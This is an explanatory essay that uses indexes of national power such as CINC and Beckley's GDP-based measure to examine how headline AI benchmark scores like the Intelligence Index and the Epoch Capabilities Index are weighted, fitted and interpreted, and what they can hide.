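# What indexes of national power can teach about headline AI benchmark scores

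## How a country's power is put into one number

An index of national power is a number that sums up how strong a country is compared with others. Political scientists compute such indexes from statistics like army size or steel production, mostly to study why wars break out. The best known is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which gives each state a score for each year from 1816 on. It comes from Correlates of War, an academic project that collects data on wars and the states that fight them.

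Organisations that test artificial intelligence publish similar numbers. They run an AI model through several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a scoring rule, and combine the results into one headline score used to rank the model against its competitors. Scholars of international relations have had half a century to find out where their own single number misleads. Some of their findings may also apply to headline scores, but others may not, because a test result isn't a physical quantity like a ton of steel.

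Indexes of national power and headline AI benchmark scores are both composite indexes. A composite index combines several measurements, called indicators, into one number. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) adds that a model of the thing being measured should guide how the indicators are combined. The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) is a good example to learn from because it has only six indicators and the arithmetic is simple.

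### What the number was for

*Geopolitics and the Measurement of National Power* (Höhn, 2011) traces the index to J. David Singer, an American political scientist who started Correlates of War in 1963 to gather quantitative data on wars since 1816. Many of the theories that such data could test concern how power is distributed among states, and they contradict each other. The textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* describes two prominent ones. Balance-of-power theory predicts that states of roughly equal strength will keep the peace, since neither can impose its will on the other. Power-transition theory predicts that equality is dangerous, because a rising state that has nearly caught up with the dominant one may fight to change an order that suits its rival.

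Testing these predictions requires knowing how strong each state was relative to the others, year by year, over a long period. Researchers therefore need numbers rather than historians' descriptions of each country. They commonly divide one state's CINC by another's and check whether the ratio is associated with war or with peace. Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published the index in 1972 for a study of this sort, "Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War, 1820–1965". Their first data covered only the major powers. The Correlates of War project later extended the data to all states, and its current release, *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, runs from 1816 to 2022.

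The formula was more settled than the question of what the number measures. Höhn points out that Singer and his co-authors still wrote of "power indices" in 1972. The project later became more careful. Its codebook, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017), defines power as a nation's ability to exercise and resist influence, and treats material capabilities as only one of the things power depends on. The codebook also says the project does not aim to build the best possible predictor of success in diplomacy, crisis or war.

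That disclaimer matters because people do use power indexes for other purposes. In *Methods of National Power Analysis*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Kitchen (2026) accepts aggregate power as a useful baseline for scholars who build theories about major war. He objects when policymakers use the same number to judge what a country can get done, because that depends on which of its resources matter in a particular dispute.

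### The six indicators

CINC has two indicators for each of three dimensions.

| Dimension | Indicator | What the project counts |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Total population | Inhabitants |
| Demographic | Urban population | People in cities of at least 100,000 (from 2002, at least 300,000) |
| Industrial | Iron and steel | Tons of iron produced until 1895, tons of steel from 1896 |
| Industrial | Energy | Consumption, converted into tons of coal |
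| Military | Soldiers | Regular troops ready for combat on 1 January, without reserves |
| Military | Military spending | Pounds until 1913, US dollars from 1914 |

Höhn reports that Bremer thought the dimensions differed in how soon they matter. Armies are power already realised, industry is potential for the middle term, and population is potential for the long run. So CINC adds together things that would matter at different points in a conflict.

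The main constraint on the choice of indicators was that each had to mean roughly the same thing in 1816 as it does now, and in very different societies. According to the codebook, this ruled out many indicators, and the evidence tends to be worse for older figures. The project often fills gaps in the records by drawing a line between the known values on either side, or by fitting a trend.

### The calculation

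For each year the project adds up each indicator over all states, which gives six world totals. It divides each state's value by the world total, which gives the state six shares. Then it takes the plain average:

share of a state in an indicator = the state's value ÷ the sum of all states' values

CINC = (population share + urban population share + steel share + energy share + soldiers share + military spending share) ÷ 6

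In the codebook's example, a state has 300 soldiers in a world with 20,000, so its share is 0.015. A state with shares of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076 gets a CINC of 0.031, or 3.1% of the world's capabilities. The score always lies between 0 and 1.

The formula involves four decisions that the builder of any composite index has to make. The first is which indicators to use. The second is how to normalise them, which means putting indicators with different units on a common scale. CINC converts each indicator to a state's share of the world total, so tons of steel and dollars of military spending both become fractions that can be added. As a result, CINC measures only relative standing. If a state doubles its steel output in a year when every other state does the same, its score does not change. *Measuring National Power* (Kadera and Sorokin, 2004) showed that changing the group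 of states being compared also introduces errors.

An index's weights set how much each indicator counts. CINC gives each indicator a sixth of the total, and this is a value judgement, as all weights are, according to the OECD handbook. *Relative National Power (POWER) Codebook* (Moyer, Markle and colleagues, 2024) compares CINC with three rival indexes. Military spending counts for 16.67% in CINC and 29% in the Hillebrand-Herman Index. In Moyer and colleagues' own Global Power Index, it counts for 40% in the years up to 1944 and 20% since 2005. Each indicator also contains a less visible judgement. For example, CINC counts heads, which treats all soldiers as equal, an assumption that CINC's own codebook calls "sometimes questionable".

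The last decision is how to combine the weighted indicators. CINC adds them, which allows compensation, meaning that a high value on one indicator makes up for a low value on another. One percentage point of the world's steel always counts as much as one percentage point of the world's soldiers, so states with different mixtures of the two can get the same score.

When the project lacks a figure, it averages the shares that remain, so if a state has five known indicators, each counts for a fifth. In version 5.0 of the data, all six indicators were available for 83.29% of the entries (an entry is one state in one year), five for another 13.76%, and four or fewer for the rest.

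### Two invented states

Compensation is easiest to see in an example. Suppose State A and State B have the following shares of the world total.

| Indicator | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 20% | 4% |
| Urban population | 20% | 5% |
| Steel | 50% | 5% |
| Energy | 25% | 15% |
| Soldiers | 10% | 6% |
| Military spending | 15% | 40% |
| **CINC** | **23.3%** | **12.5%** |

State A's score is nearly twice State B's, even though State B spends more than two and a half times as much on its military. State B leads on the two military indicators, averaging 23% to State A's 12.5%. State A's overall lead comes from its population and industry. It produces half the world's steel, which alone contributes 8.3 of its 23.3 points.

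State B could not close the gap by spending more on its military either. As long as State A keeps its 15% of world military spending, State B's share can't exceed 85%. Even at 85%, with everything else unchanged, State B would score 20% and still rank below State A.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the index is used for. State A's lead may well be right for a long war of attrition, in which steel and people turn into weapons and armies over several years, but it is probably wrong for a war that ends within a month. The weights determine which kind of power the index measures, and a small change in them can change the ranking. With 40% of the weight on military spending, as in the Global Power Index for the years before 1945, and the other 60% spread evenly over the remaining five indicators, State A scores 21.0% and State B 20.2%. With 42% of the weight on military spending, they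 are almost exactly level.

### Fifteen million soldiers

Because of this arithmetic, one mistyped number can roughly double a country's score. Version 3.0 of the Correlates of War project's data gave Russia's military personnel in 2000 as 15200, in thousands, or 15.2 million soldiers. The correct entry was 1004, or about one million. According to the project, version 3.01 corrected only this value, out of some 72,000, and Russia's CINC for the year fell from 0.11 to 0.05.

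Of Russia's six shares, only its share of the world's soldiers had changed. CINC is the average of the six, so a fall of 0.06 in CINC means that this share fell by about six times as much, 0.36. Because the published scores are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.42. Plausible troop numbers give a fall of about this size. Suppose that all other states together had 22 million soldiers. With the wrong entry, Russia has 15.2 million out of 37.2 million, or 41%. With the right one, it has 1 million out of 23 million, a little over 4%. The difference is about 36.5 percentage points, and a sixth of that is about 6 points, or 0.06 in CINC.

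Russia's 14 million nonexistent soldiers also made other countries' scores wrong, because they raised the world total and so lowered every other country's share. On the same assumption, a state with a tenth of the world's real soldiers would have appeared to have about 6%.

Averaging cut the error to a sixth of its size, and ordinary revisions hardly change the index. Version 3.0 had rebuilt the entire energy series, yet its scores correlated at 0.99 with those of the previous version. But averaging also made the error harder to notice. Anyone who checked the column for soldiers would have found a Russian army fifteen times too large, while the CINC score showed only a former superpower with 11% of the world's capabilities, which does not look absurd.

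A composite index can also jump without a typing error. Kitchen recalls that when Nigeria revised the basis of its economic statistics in 2014, its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year, rose by 89% overnight. CINC does not include GDP, but many other power formulas do, and Nigeria's score in those would have almost doubled even though nothing in the country had changed.

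### How widely scholars use it, and what they could use instead

CINC has still become the default measure. *The Balance of Power and War* reports about 1,200 Google Scholar results for the phrase "CINC score" between 2000 and 2025, and remarks that a conflict study without the measure is hard to find. Moyer and colleagues name CINC and the size of the economy as the two most popular measures of state power in quantitative research. The Correlates of War project calls its own scores "ubiquitous" in *(NMC) Data v7 Available, New Data Host*.

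CINC's popularity is weak evidence of its quality, though. Höhn attributes its success to its data, because no competitor offered figures for so many countries over so many years. A researcher who needs a number for Bavaria in 1850, for example, uses CINC because no other index has one.

Höhn counted 69 operational power formulas, meaning ones that can actually be calculated. The earliest dates from 1741, when the German pastor and statistician Johann Peter Süßmilch reasoned that if two countries have equal populations, the one with the smaller area is more powerful, which amounts to multiplying population by population density. All the others appeared between 1936 and 2010. The formulas use between two and 236 variables. Höhn classes the weights in 73% of them as arbitrary. Another 17% derive their weights purely by mathematical or statistical procedures, and the remaining 10% draw on surveys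 of how powerful people think countries are.

*The Balance of Power and War* compares many current measures and finds that they all correlate strongly. The choice among them may therefore matter little in a study of thousands of pairs of states, where errors about individual countries may cancel out. It matters more to someone who wants to know about one country, because measures that correlate strongly across the whole world can still be badly wrong about a single state.

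### The argument from power indexes to AI scores

Readers of headline scores are usually in the position of the person who wants to know about one country. They want to know what a particular model can do. The case for worrying on their behalf can be put as an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. An index of national power can hide a domain in which a country is weak, because strength in other domains makes up for it.
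2. Evaluators build headline AI scores in the same way.
3. Therefore a headline AI score can hide a domain in which a model is weak, and can overstate the model's general capability.

State A is enough to establish the first premise arithmetically. The OECD handbook lists the same danger among the drawbacks of composite indexes, which "may disguise serious failings in some dimensions" if their construction is not transparent. CINC's construction is very transparent, since Correlates of War publishes all six indicators next to the score. So the score hides failings when people quote it without the indicators, and a reader can still find those failings in the published data.

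Kitchen goes further and argues that different kinds of power have no common unit and mostly cannot be converted into one another, so a single total "makes little or no sense." If the same were true of AI models, there would be no general capability for a headline score to measure, which is a more serious problem than a score that hides a weakness.

One prominent headline score resembles CINC on its face. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, is a weighted average of nine evaluations. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sorts them into four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general) and gives each category 25% of the weight. A model that scores 90 in three categories and 10 in the fourth therefore averages 70, the same as a model that scores 70 in all four. Other headline scores may be built differently, and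 the Intelligence Index may differ from CINC in decisions other than weighting.

A headline score overstates a model's general capability if the model does worse, on average, over the whole range of tasks the score is supposed to summarise than on the tasks in the index. A score can hide a weakness without overstating anything. Nobody could tell from State A's 23.3% that it has a small army, but if the six indicators cover everything that makes up national power and deserve equal weight, the figure is exactly right. Now suppose that merchant shipping is also part of national power, with the same weight as the other six indicators, and that State A owns 2% of the world's ships. Its average over seven indicators is 20.3%, so the published 23.3% is too high.

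So the premises support only the first half of the conclusion, that the index hides a weakness. The second half, that the index overstates the model's ability, also requires showing that the index omits or underweights what the model is bad at.

An index can also understate a country's power or a model's ability by leaving out its strengths. If State B owned 60% of the world's ships, adding ships as a seventh indicator would raise its average from 12.5% to 19.3%. Similarly, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is primarily a test of English text, and the company tests speech and other languages separately. A model that is unusually good at Swahili, or at understanding a caller on a bad telephone line, earns no points on the Index for that skill.

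## How headline AI scores are computed

Like CINC, the Intelligence Index is a weighted average. The other leading headline score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), instead comes from a statistical model. Its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, fits the model to a large collection of benchmark results to estimate each AI model's capability.

The two designs suit different data. Artificial Analysis runs its own tests under the same conditions for every model, so it has a full set of results to average. Epoch AI gathers results from many sources, and most models have results for only some of the tests.

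### The Intelligence Index

The current version, 5.0.1, dates from November 2026. Artificial Analysis gives its nine evaluations these weights:

| Category | Evaluation | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce files for simulated business projects | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out office workflows across several apps | 5% |
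| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source software well enough for its maintainer to accept the change | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete computing tasks by typing commands | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out research workflows by typing commands | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
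| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions without guessing | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard exam questions | 10% |

The Index is a weighted sum of scores from nine evaluations. Eight of these scores are already percentages, so they need no conversion. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66 tasks, and a model attempts each one three times. The model's score is the percentage of those 198 attempts that pass every test.

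AA-Omniscience counts toward the sum in two parts. Accuracy, the share of 3,000 questions that the model answers correctly, has a weight of 10%. One minus the hallucination rate, which is how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer, has a weight of 5%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), so it earned 41% of the 5 possible points, or about 2.

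The science category shows how the sum works for two real models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5.0 on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 61% on the physics problems. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 58% and 69%. Their points from science were:

Claude Opus 5.5: 0.15 × 59 + 0.10 × 61 = 14.95

GPT-6.1 Sol: 0.15 × 58 + 0.10 × 69 = 15.6

Dividing by the category's 25% share, as Sebastian Raschka does in his profiles of AI models, gives science scores of 59.8 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.4 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 still had the higher Index, 58 to 55, because its lead in the rest of the Index more than made up for its lower science score, just as State A's steel made up for its small army.

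### From a rating to a score

AA-Briefcase grades tasks that have no single right answer, such as writing a business report, so its score isn't a percentage. Part of the grade comes from a checklist of pass-or-fail criteria. The rest comes from comparisons in which an AI judge, drawn from a panel of three, looks at two models' files for the same task and picks the one with the better analysis or the more professional presentation, or declares a tie.

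Artificial Analysis turns the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the kind used in chess. The gap between two ratings indicates how often the higher-rated side should win. A chess player who is 200 points ahead should take about three quarters of the points. Artificial Analysis also turns the checklist results into artificial matches, in which the model that meets more of the criteria does better, and includes them in the same calculation.

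Match results only reveal differences between ratings, so the scale needs a fixed point. Artificial Analysis sets OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at medium reasoning effort, to 1000. It then converts every rating into a score between 0 and 1:

score = (rating − 500) ÷ 2000

The Index converts AA-Briefcase ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, counting ratings below 500 as 0 and ratings above 2500 as 1. GPT-5.5's rating of 1000 becomes (1000 − 500) ÷ 2000 = 0.25. The highest rating at the launch of version 5.0, 1812 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, becomes (1812 − 500) ÷ 2000 = 0.656. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, so it adds 9.8 points to Claude Sonnet 5.5's Index and 3.75 points to GPT-5.5's.

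Artificial Analysis chose both the 500 and the 2000, and the 2000 affects a lead in the same way as the benchmark's weight. With the same two ratings, dividing by 1500 instead would increase Claude Sonnet 5.5's lead from 6.1 points to 8.1, as would giving AA-Briefcase a weight of 20%.

A state's CINC can fall merely because other states grow. Artificial Analysis avoids this by freezing a model's rating when it adds the model to the Index, so a stronger competitor added later does not lower the older model's score. The company may still change the conversion range as models improve.

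### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the ECI to solve two problems. First, benchmarks saturate. Within years or even months of a benchmark's release, the best models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. Second, researchers can compare two models directly only if both have been tested on the same benchmark. The paper's dataset covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but contained only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores. An average over such patchy data would depend heavily on which benchmarks each model happened to be tested on.

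The ECI now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' own reports for the remaining 14.

The method adapts item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

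expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Capability is a property of the AI model, and Epoch AI publishes it as the ECI. Difficulty and slope are properties of the benchmark. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. More capable models should score above 50%, and less capable ones below. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability.

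Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty of both, so its expected scores are:

WeirdML: 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.08 × 4.6)) = 59%

ARC-AGI: 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.21 × 4.6)) = 72%

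The first three rows below are Epoch AI's figures, and the last two follow from the same formula.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 170 | 88% | 99.4% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

A model that scores 80% on ARC-AGI has an ECI about 13 points higher than one that scores 20%. On WeirdML, the difference is about 35 points. ARC-AGI is therefore good at separating models with ECI scores between 140 and 150, but it barely separates a model at 170 from one at 174. WeirdML separates models less sharply, but over a much wider range.

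### Estimating everything at once

Epoch AI has to work out all three quantities from the scores alone. Estimates of a model's capability and a test's difficulty depend on each other, because a high score could mean either a capable model or an easy test. The quantities can still be estimated because some models have taken several tests.

Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1, and there are three models, P, Q and R. Model P takes both benchmarks and scores 50% on the first and 27% on the second. The 50% means that P's capability equals the first benchmark's difficulty, and the 27% means that the second benchmark is 10 points harder, because 1 ÷ (1 + exp(0.1 × 10)) is 27%. Model Q takes only the first benchmark and model R only the second, and both score 50%. So Q is level with P, and R is 10 points above both, although Q and R never took the same test. A plain average of the available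 scores would have put Q and R level at 50% and P last at 38.5%.

The comparison of Q with R depends entirely on P, though. If P is unusually bad at the kind of task in the second benchmark, that benchmark looks harder than it is and R is rated too highly. In the real data, many models link the benchmarks, so one unusual model has less effect.

Ho and colleagues used least squares to find the values that best fit all the scores. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which finds a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope together. The method doesn't use a model's release date or how much computing power went into it. The published ECI is the mean of the plausible values for a model's capability. Epoch AI also publishes a 90% credible interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those values.

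The method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. Noise is greatest for scores near 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. For example, if a benchmark's results typically stray from the formula by 10 percentage points around 50%, they should stray by about 6 points around 90%.

The formula does not determine a unique scale. The expected scores would stay the same if every capability and difficulty rose by 100, or if they all doubled and the slopes halved. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at 150. These two scores have no credible intervals because they are set by definition. Every other model's interval describes where it stands relative to these two.

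Ratios of ECI scores, unlike ratios of CINC scores, are meaningless because the ECI's zero is arbitrary. A model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a difference of 10 points is half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The credible interval covers uncertainty about the numbers in the formula, but not about whether the formula itself is right. If a model has an important weakness that none of the 59 benchmarks tests, that weakness does not widen the interval.

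### Which results count

Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%. Scores outside that range give little information about a model's position on the scale. A result of 99% on ARC-AGI shows that a model is far above 145, but not how far. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including the extreme ones.

Before fitting, Epoch AI corrects scores for lucky guesses. Random guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so a raw score of 25% becomes 0 and a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25) ÷ 75 = 60%. Epoch AI also corrects for faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, had an error rate of 43% in its first three tiers, so the highest possible score was 57% and a raw score of 40% becomes 40 ÷ 57 ≈ 70%.

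Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks with Elo ratings because the ratings don't fit on a scale from 0 to 1, according to its *FAQ*. Artificial Analysis instead converted the ratings for AA-Briefcase. The conversion needs a range that somebody has to pick, but leaving such benchmarks out removes tests of work that is easier to compare than to mark.

The indexes also differ on what counts as one model. Many models have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they answer. Artificial Analysis scores each setting separately, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at the maximum. Epoch AI takes the highest score on each benchmark across all settings, to capture the upper end of what a model can do. Its overall score may therefore combine results from different settings, although a user runs only one setting at a time.

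### Chosen weights and fitted weights

If the Intelligence Index used equal weights, as CINC does, each of its nine evaluations would count for 11.1%. AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf would together count for 22%, instead of the current 10%. Artificial Analysis chose to give FrontierCode three times the weight of GDP.pdf. It has also lowered GDP.pdf's weight, which was 10% until October 2026.

A benchmark's influence on the ECI comes from the fit, not from weights chosen by Epoch AI. It depends on the benchmark's slope, how noisy its results are, and how close its difficulty is to the capability of the model being scored. This last factor has no counterpart in CINC or the Intelligence Index. One more percentage point on FrontierCode adds 0.15 points to any model's Intelligence Index score. In the ECI, a benchmark can matter a great deal for one model and hardly at all for another, as ARC-AGI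 does for models at 150 and at 174.

In Höhn's classification of power formulas, the Intelligence Index would belong with the majority, whose weights are arbitrary, and the ECI with the minority, whose weights come from a statistical procedure. The ECI still depends on human judgement, because Epoch AI chooses which benchmarks to include. The fitted score reflects what those benchmarks have in common, so if most of them were mathematics tests, the ECI would mainly measure mathematical ability, however sound the statistics were.

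### The scores in November 2026

| Index | Model | Score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | November 2026 |
| Intelligence Index | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 | 17 November 2026 |
| Intelligence Index | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 17 November 2026 |
| Intelligence Index | Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 17 November 2026 |
| Intelligence Index | GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 17 November 2026 |
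| ECI | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 11 November 2026 |
| ECI | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 174 | 17 November 2026 |
| ECI | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 11 November 2026 |

The Intelligence Index figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, which ranks the model first of 74. Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6.2 Astra 5 points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which had 57. Epoch AI announced the ECI of 174, then a record, in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, on 11 November. Less than a week later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) placed both models at the top of the ECI, roughly level.

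The same two models lead both indexes, despite the indexes' different designs. The gap between the models differs slightly, from about 3 points on one index to almost nothing on the other. The scores of 65 and 174 can't be compared, because the first is an average of marks out of 100, while the second puts Claude Fable 5.2 above GPT-5 by 1.2 times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Scores on both indexes can change while the model stays the same. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Intelligence Index in October and 59 in November, probably because Artificial Analysis had regraded the physics problems for version 5.0.1. Lee reported an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and by 11 November it was 169. Epoch AI refits all models together whenever it adds data, and warns that a model's score may shift slightly even without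 new results for that model. CINC scores can change in a similar way, as the mistyped figure for the Russian army showed.

### What the publishers claim

When Artificial Analysis announced version 5.0 of its Index, it called the Index "our composite measure of model capabilities across tasks reflecting real-world usage today". In its methodology, it makes a broader claim, calling the Index a synthesis of "overall language model intelligence". It concedes there that the Index "may not apply directly to every use case", but says it is confident that no existing metric is a more useful synthesis for comparing language models.

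An average of nine evaluations measures performance on those nine, though one can argue about how well they reflect real use. Calling that average "intelligence" is a larger claim, which averaging the scores does not support. The Correlates of War project faced a similar choice and used the more modest term "material capabilities".

Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test and says that it aims to capture "a broad, underlying capability useful across many tasks". It gives more cautions than Artificial Analysis does. It says that absolute ECI values "are meaningless by themselves" and that only comparisons between models are informative. It also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its field, and that developers can optimise models for particular benchmarks, in which case the ECI overestimates those models' capability.

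Epoch AI claims that the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Other measures need not rise linearly with the index. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given success rate. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of this "time horizon", so a gain of 10 points would mean tasks about four times as long.

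The strongest assumption in the ECI is that a single number can represent a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is not true, and that they assumed it for simplicity, to see whether the simplest version of the method would give informative results. The Intelligence Index doesn't need this assumption, because its average would be well defined even if skill at coding were unrelated to skill at physics. CINC likewise combines numbers of soldiers with steel production without assuming that some hidden quantity produces both.

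## What the indexes count and what they leave out

CINC ranks China above the United States. In criticism summarised on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Phil Arena pointed out that few, if any, observers of world politics would agree. He faulted the index for giving raw materials too much weight and leaving out the quality of armies. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Michael Beckley argues more generally that most measures of power count gross resources, or everything a country has. He says they should count net resources, or what remains after the country uses what it needs to run itself.

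### The costs of being large

Beckley distinguishes three kinds of cost. Production costs are the raw materials a country uses up in making things, and damage such as pollution. Welfare costs are what it spends to keep its people alive and able to work, for example on food, health care and schooling. Security costs are what it spends on policing and protecting them. A country can't use the same resources twice, so a soldier guarding a rebellious province can't invade a neighbour, and grain that farmers eat can't feed an army.

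CINC deducts none of these costs and even counts some of them as strengths. If a steelworks burns twice as much coal as it needs, the waste raises the country's share of world energy consumption, and therefore its score. Another hundred million people to feed also raise the score, however little they produce.

Beckley calls some of CINC's rankings nonsensical. The index rates China as twice as powerful as the United States and Israel as one of the weakest states in the Middle East. In the 1990s it put Russia above Germany, France and the United Kingdom combined. Israel scores low because it has about 0.1% of the world's people and hardly any steel industry, and CINC has no indicator for training or technology.

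China's high CINC score comes largely from steel. An older release of the data already had China ahead of the United States in 2007, by 0.199 to 0.142, and the Chinese steel industry has grown a great deal since. In 2022 China made about 54% of the world's steel and the United States about 4%, while the United States accounted for about 39% of world military spending and China for about 13%. Each measure has a weight of one sixth, so steel puts China 8.3 percentage points ahead, and military spending gives the United States back 4.3 points, or about half as much.

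Mark Souva, who published a rival index called Material Military Power in 2023, complains that CINC relies on population and the economy when scholars want to know about military strength. His index is based on the weapons that states possess. Four of CINC's six indicators are demographic or industrial, so if the invented State A disbanded its army and stopped all military spending, it would still score 19.2%. It would still rank above State B, the world's largest military spender, whose score would reach only 13.8% even though its share of the world's soldiers and military spending would rise.

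### Beckley's substitute

Nobody could add up all these costs for every country since 1816, so Beckley uses a stand-in. He multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per person:

net power = GDP × (GDP ÷ population) = GDP² ÷ population

GDP represents the size of the economy. GDP per person represents its efficiency, because a poor country uses most of what it makes to sustain its people. Süßmilch's 1741 formula has the same structure, but uses population instead of GDP and area instead of population.

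Doubling a country's population doubles its score if income per person stays the same, while doubling income per person quadruples the score if the population stays the same. An extra inhabitant raises the score only by producing more than half the national average, whereas every extra inhabitant raises a country's CINC score.

The Soviet Union of the 1970s and 1980s shows how the two approaches differ. CINC ranked it above the United States from the early 1970s until the late 1980s. It had more soldiers, and in 1980 it made about 148 million tons of steel, compared with 101 million in the United States. But about a fifth of its workers were on farms, and it had to import grain. It also kept more than forty divisions near its border with China. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for 1973, the United States had 2.3 times the Soviet GDP and 2.8 times the GDP per person. Beckley's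 formula multiplies these ratios, which makes the United States 6.4 times as powerful. By 1990 the result was nearly 10.

The Soviet Union's breakup in 1991 fits Beckley's formula much better than CINC, but this is weaker evidence for net measures than it looks, because GDP, a gross measure, also puts the United States far ahead. Arena's alternative index, which relies mostly on military spending, rates the two countries about level in conventional military strength during the Cold War. They may well have been level while differing greatly in how long they could afford to maintain that strength.

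The result of Beckley's formula also depends on how GDP is converted to a common currency. At market exchange rates, US GDP in 2022 was about 1.4 times China's, and the formula makes the United States almost nine times as powerful. Adjusted for China's lower prices, China's GDP was about 1.2 times that of the United States, and the formula makes the United States about three times as powerful. Either way, it ranks the United States above China, the reverse of CINC's ranking. Beckley also reports that his measure predicts the outcomes of past wars and disputes better than gross measures do.

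### What a model's answers cost

A headline AI score could mislead in the same way if it counted a model's successes and ignored the resources they required, most obviously computing. Since June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) has published the average cost and time per task next to each model's Intelligence Index, but neither changes the score.

Costs differ greatly between models. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5.0 of the Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at $10.04 per task, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27. If 3 points on the Index meant 3 more successes in every 100 tasks, each extra success would cost about $292, since 100 tasks would cost $1,004 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $127 with GPT-6.1 Sol. That is a low price for a legal contract but far too high for a restaurant booking.

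Beckley's remedy doesn't work for benchmark scores. In June, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 at $0.04 per task and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 at $1.78. Dividing score by cost would rate DeepSeek's model 35 times better, but that doesn't help someone with a task that only Claude Opus 4.8 can do. Also, a state's costs use up the resources that make it powerful, whereas a model's user pays for the computing, which doesn't reduce what the model can do.

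Leaving out the cost of computing does not make the Index overstate a model's capability, but it can mislead buyers, because the best-known score is usually the one at maximum effort. At low effort, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.98 per task and scores 35. A company that can afford only low effort gets a model that scores 23 points below the top of the ranking.

The ECI is a more thoroughly gross measure, because Epoch AI counts only a model's best result on each benchmark. This is useful for judging whether any user could get a model to do something dangerous, but it favours models that have had more tries. Suppose a model is tested in five equally good settings, and chance varies each result with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The best of the five results will be about 3.5 points too high on average, whereas the result for a model tested in only one setting will have no such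 bias.

### Wrong answers and broken rules

Wrong answers are a different kind of drawback, because they come from the model itself. The Intelligence Index already partly penalizes them through AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. In the January 2026 results given in *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.5, but it also guessed more often when it lacked the answer.

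| | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 54% | 43% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly) | 88% | 58% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 40% | 33% |
| AA-Omniscience's own score (right minus wrong) | 13 | 10 |
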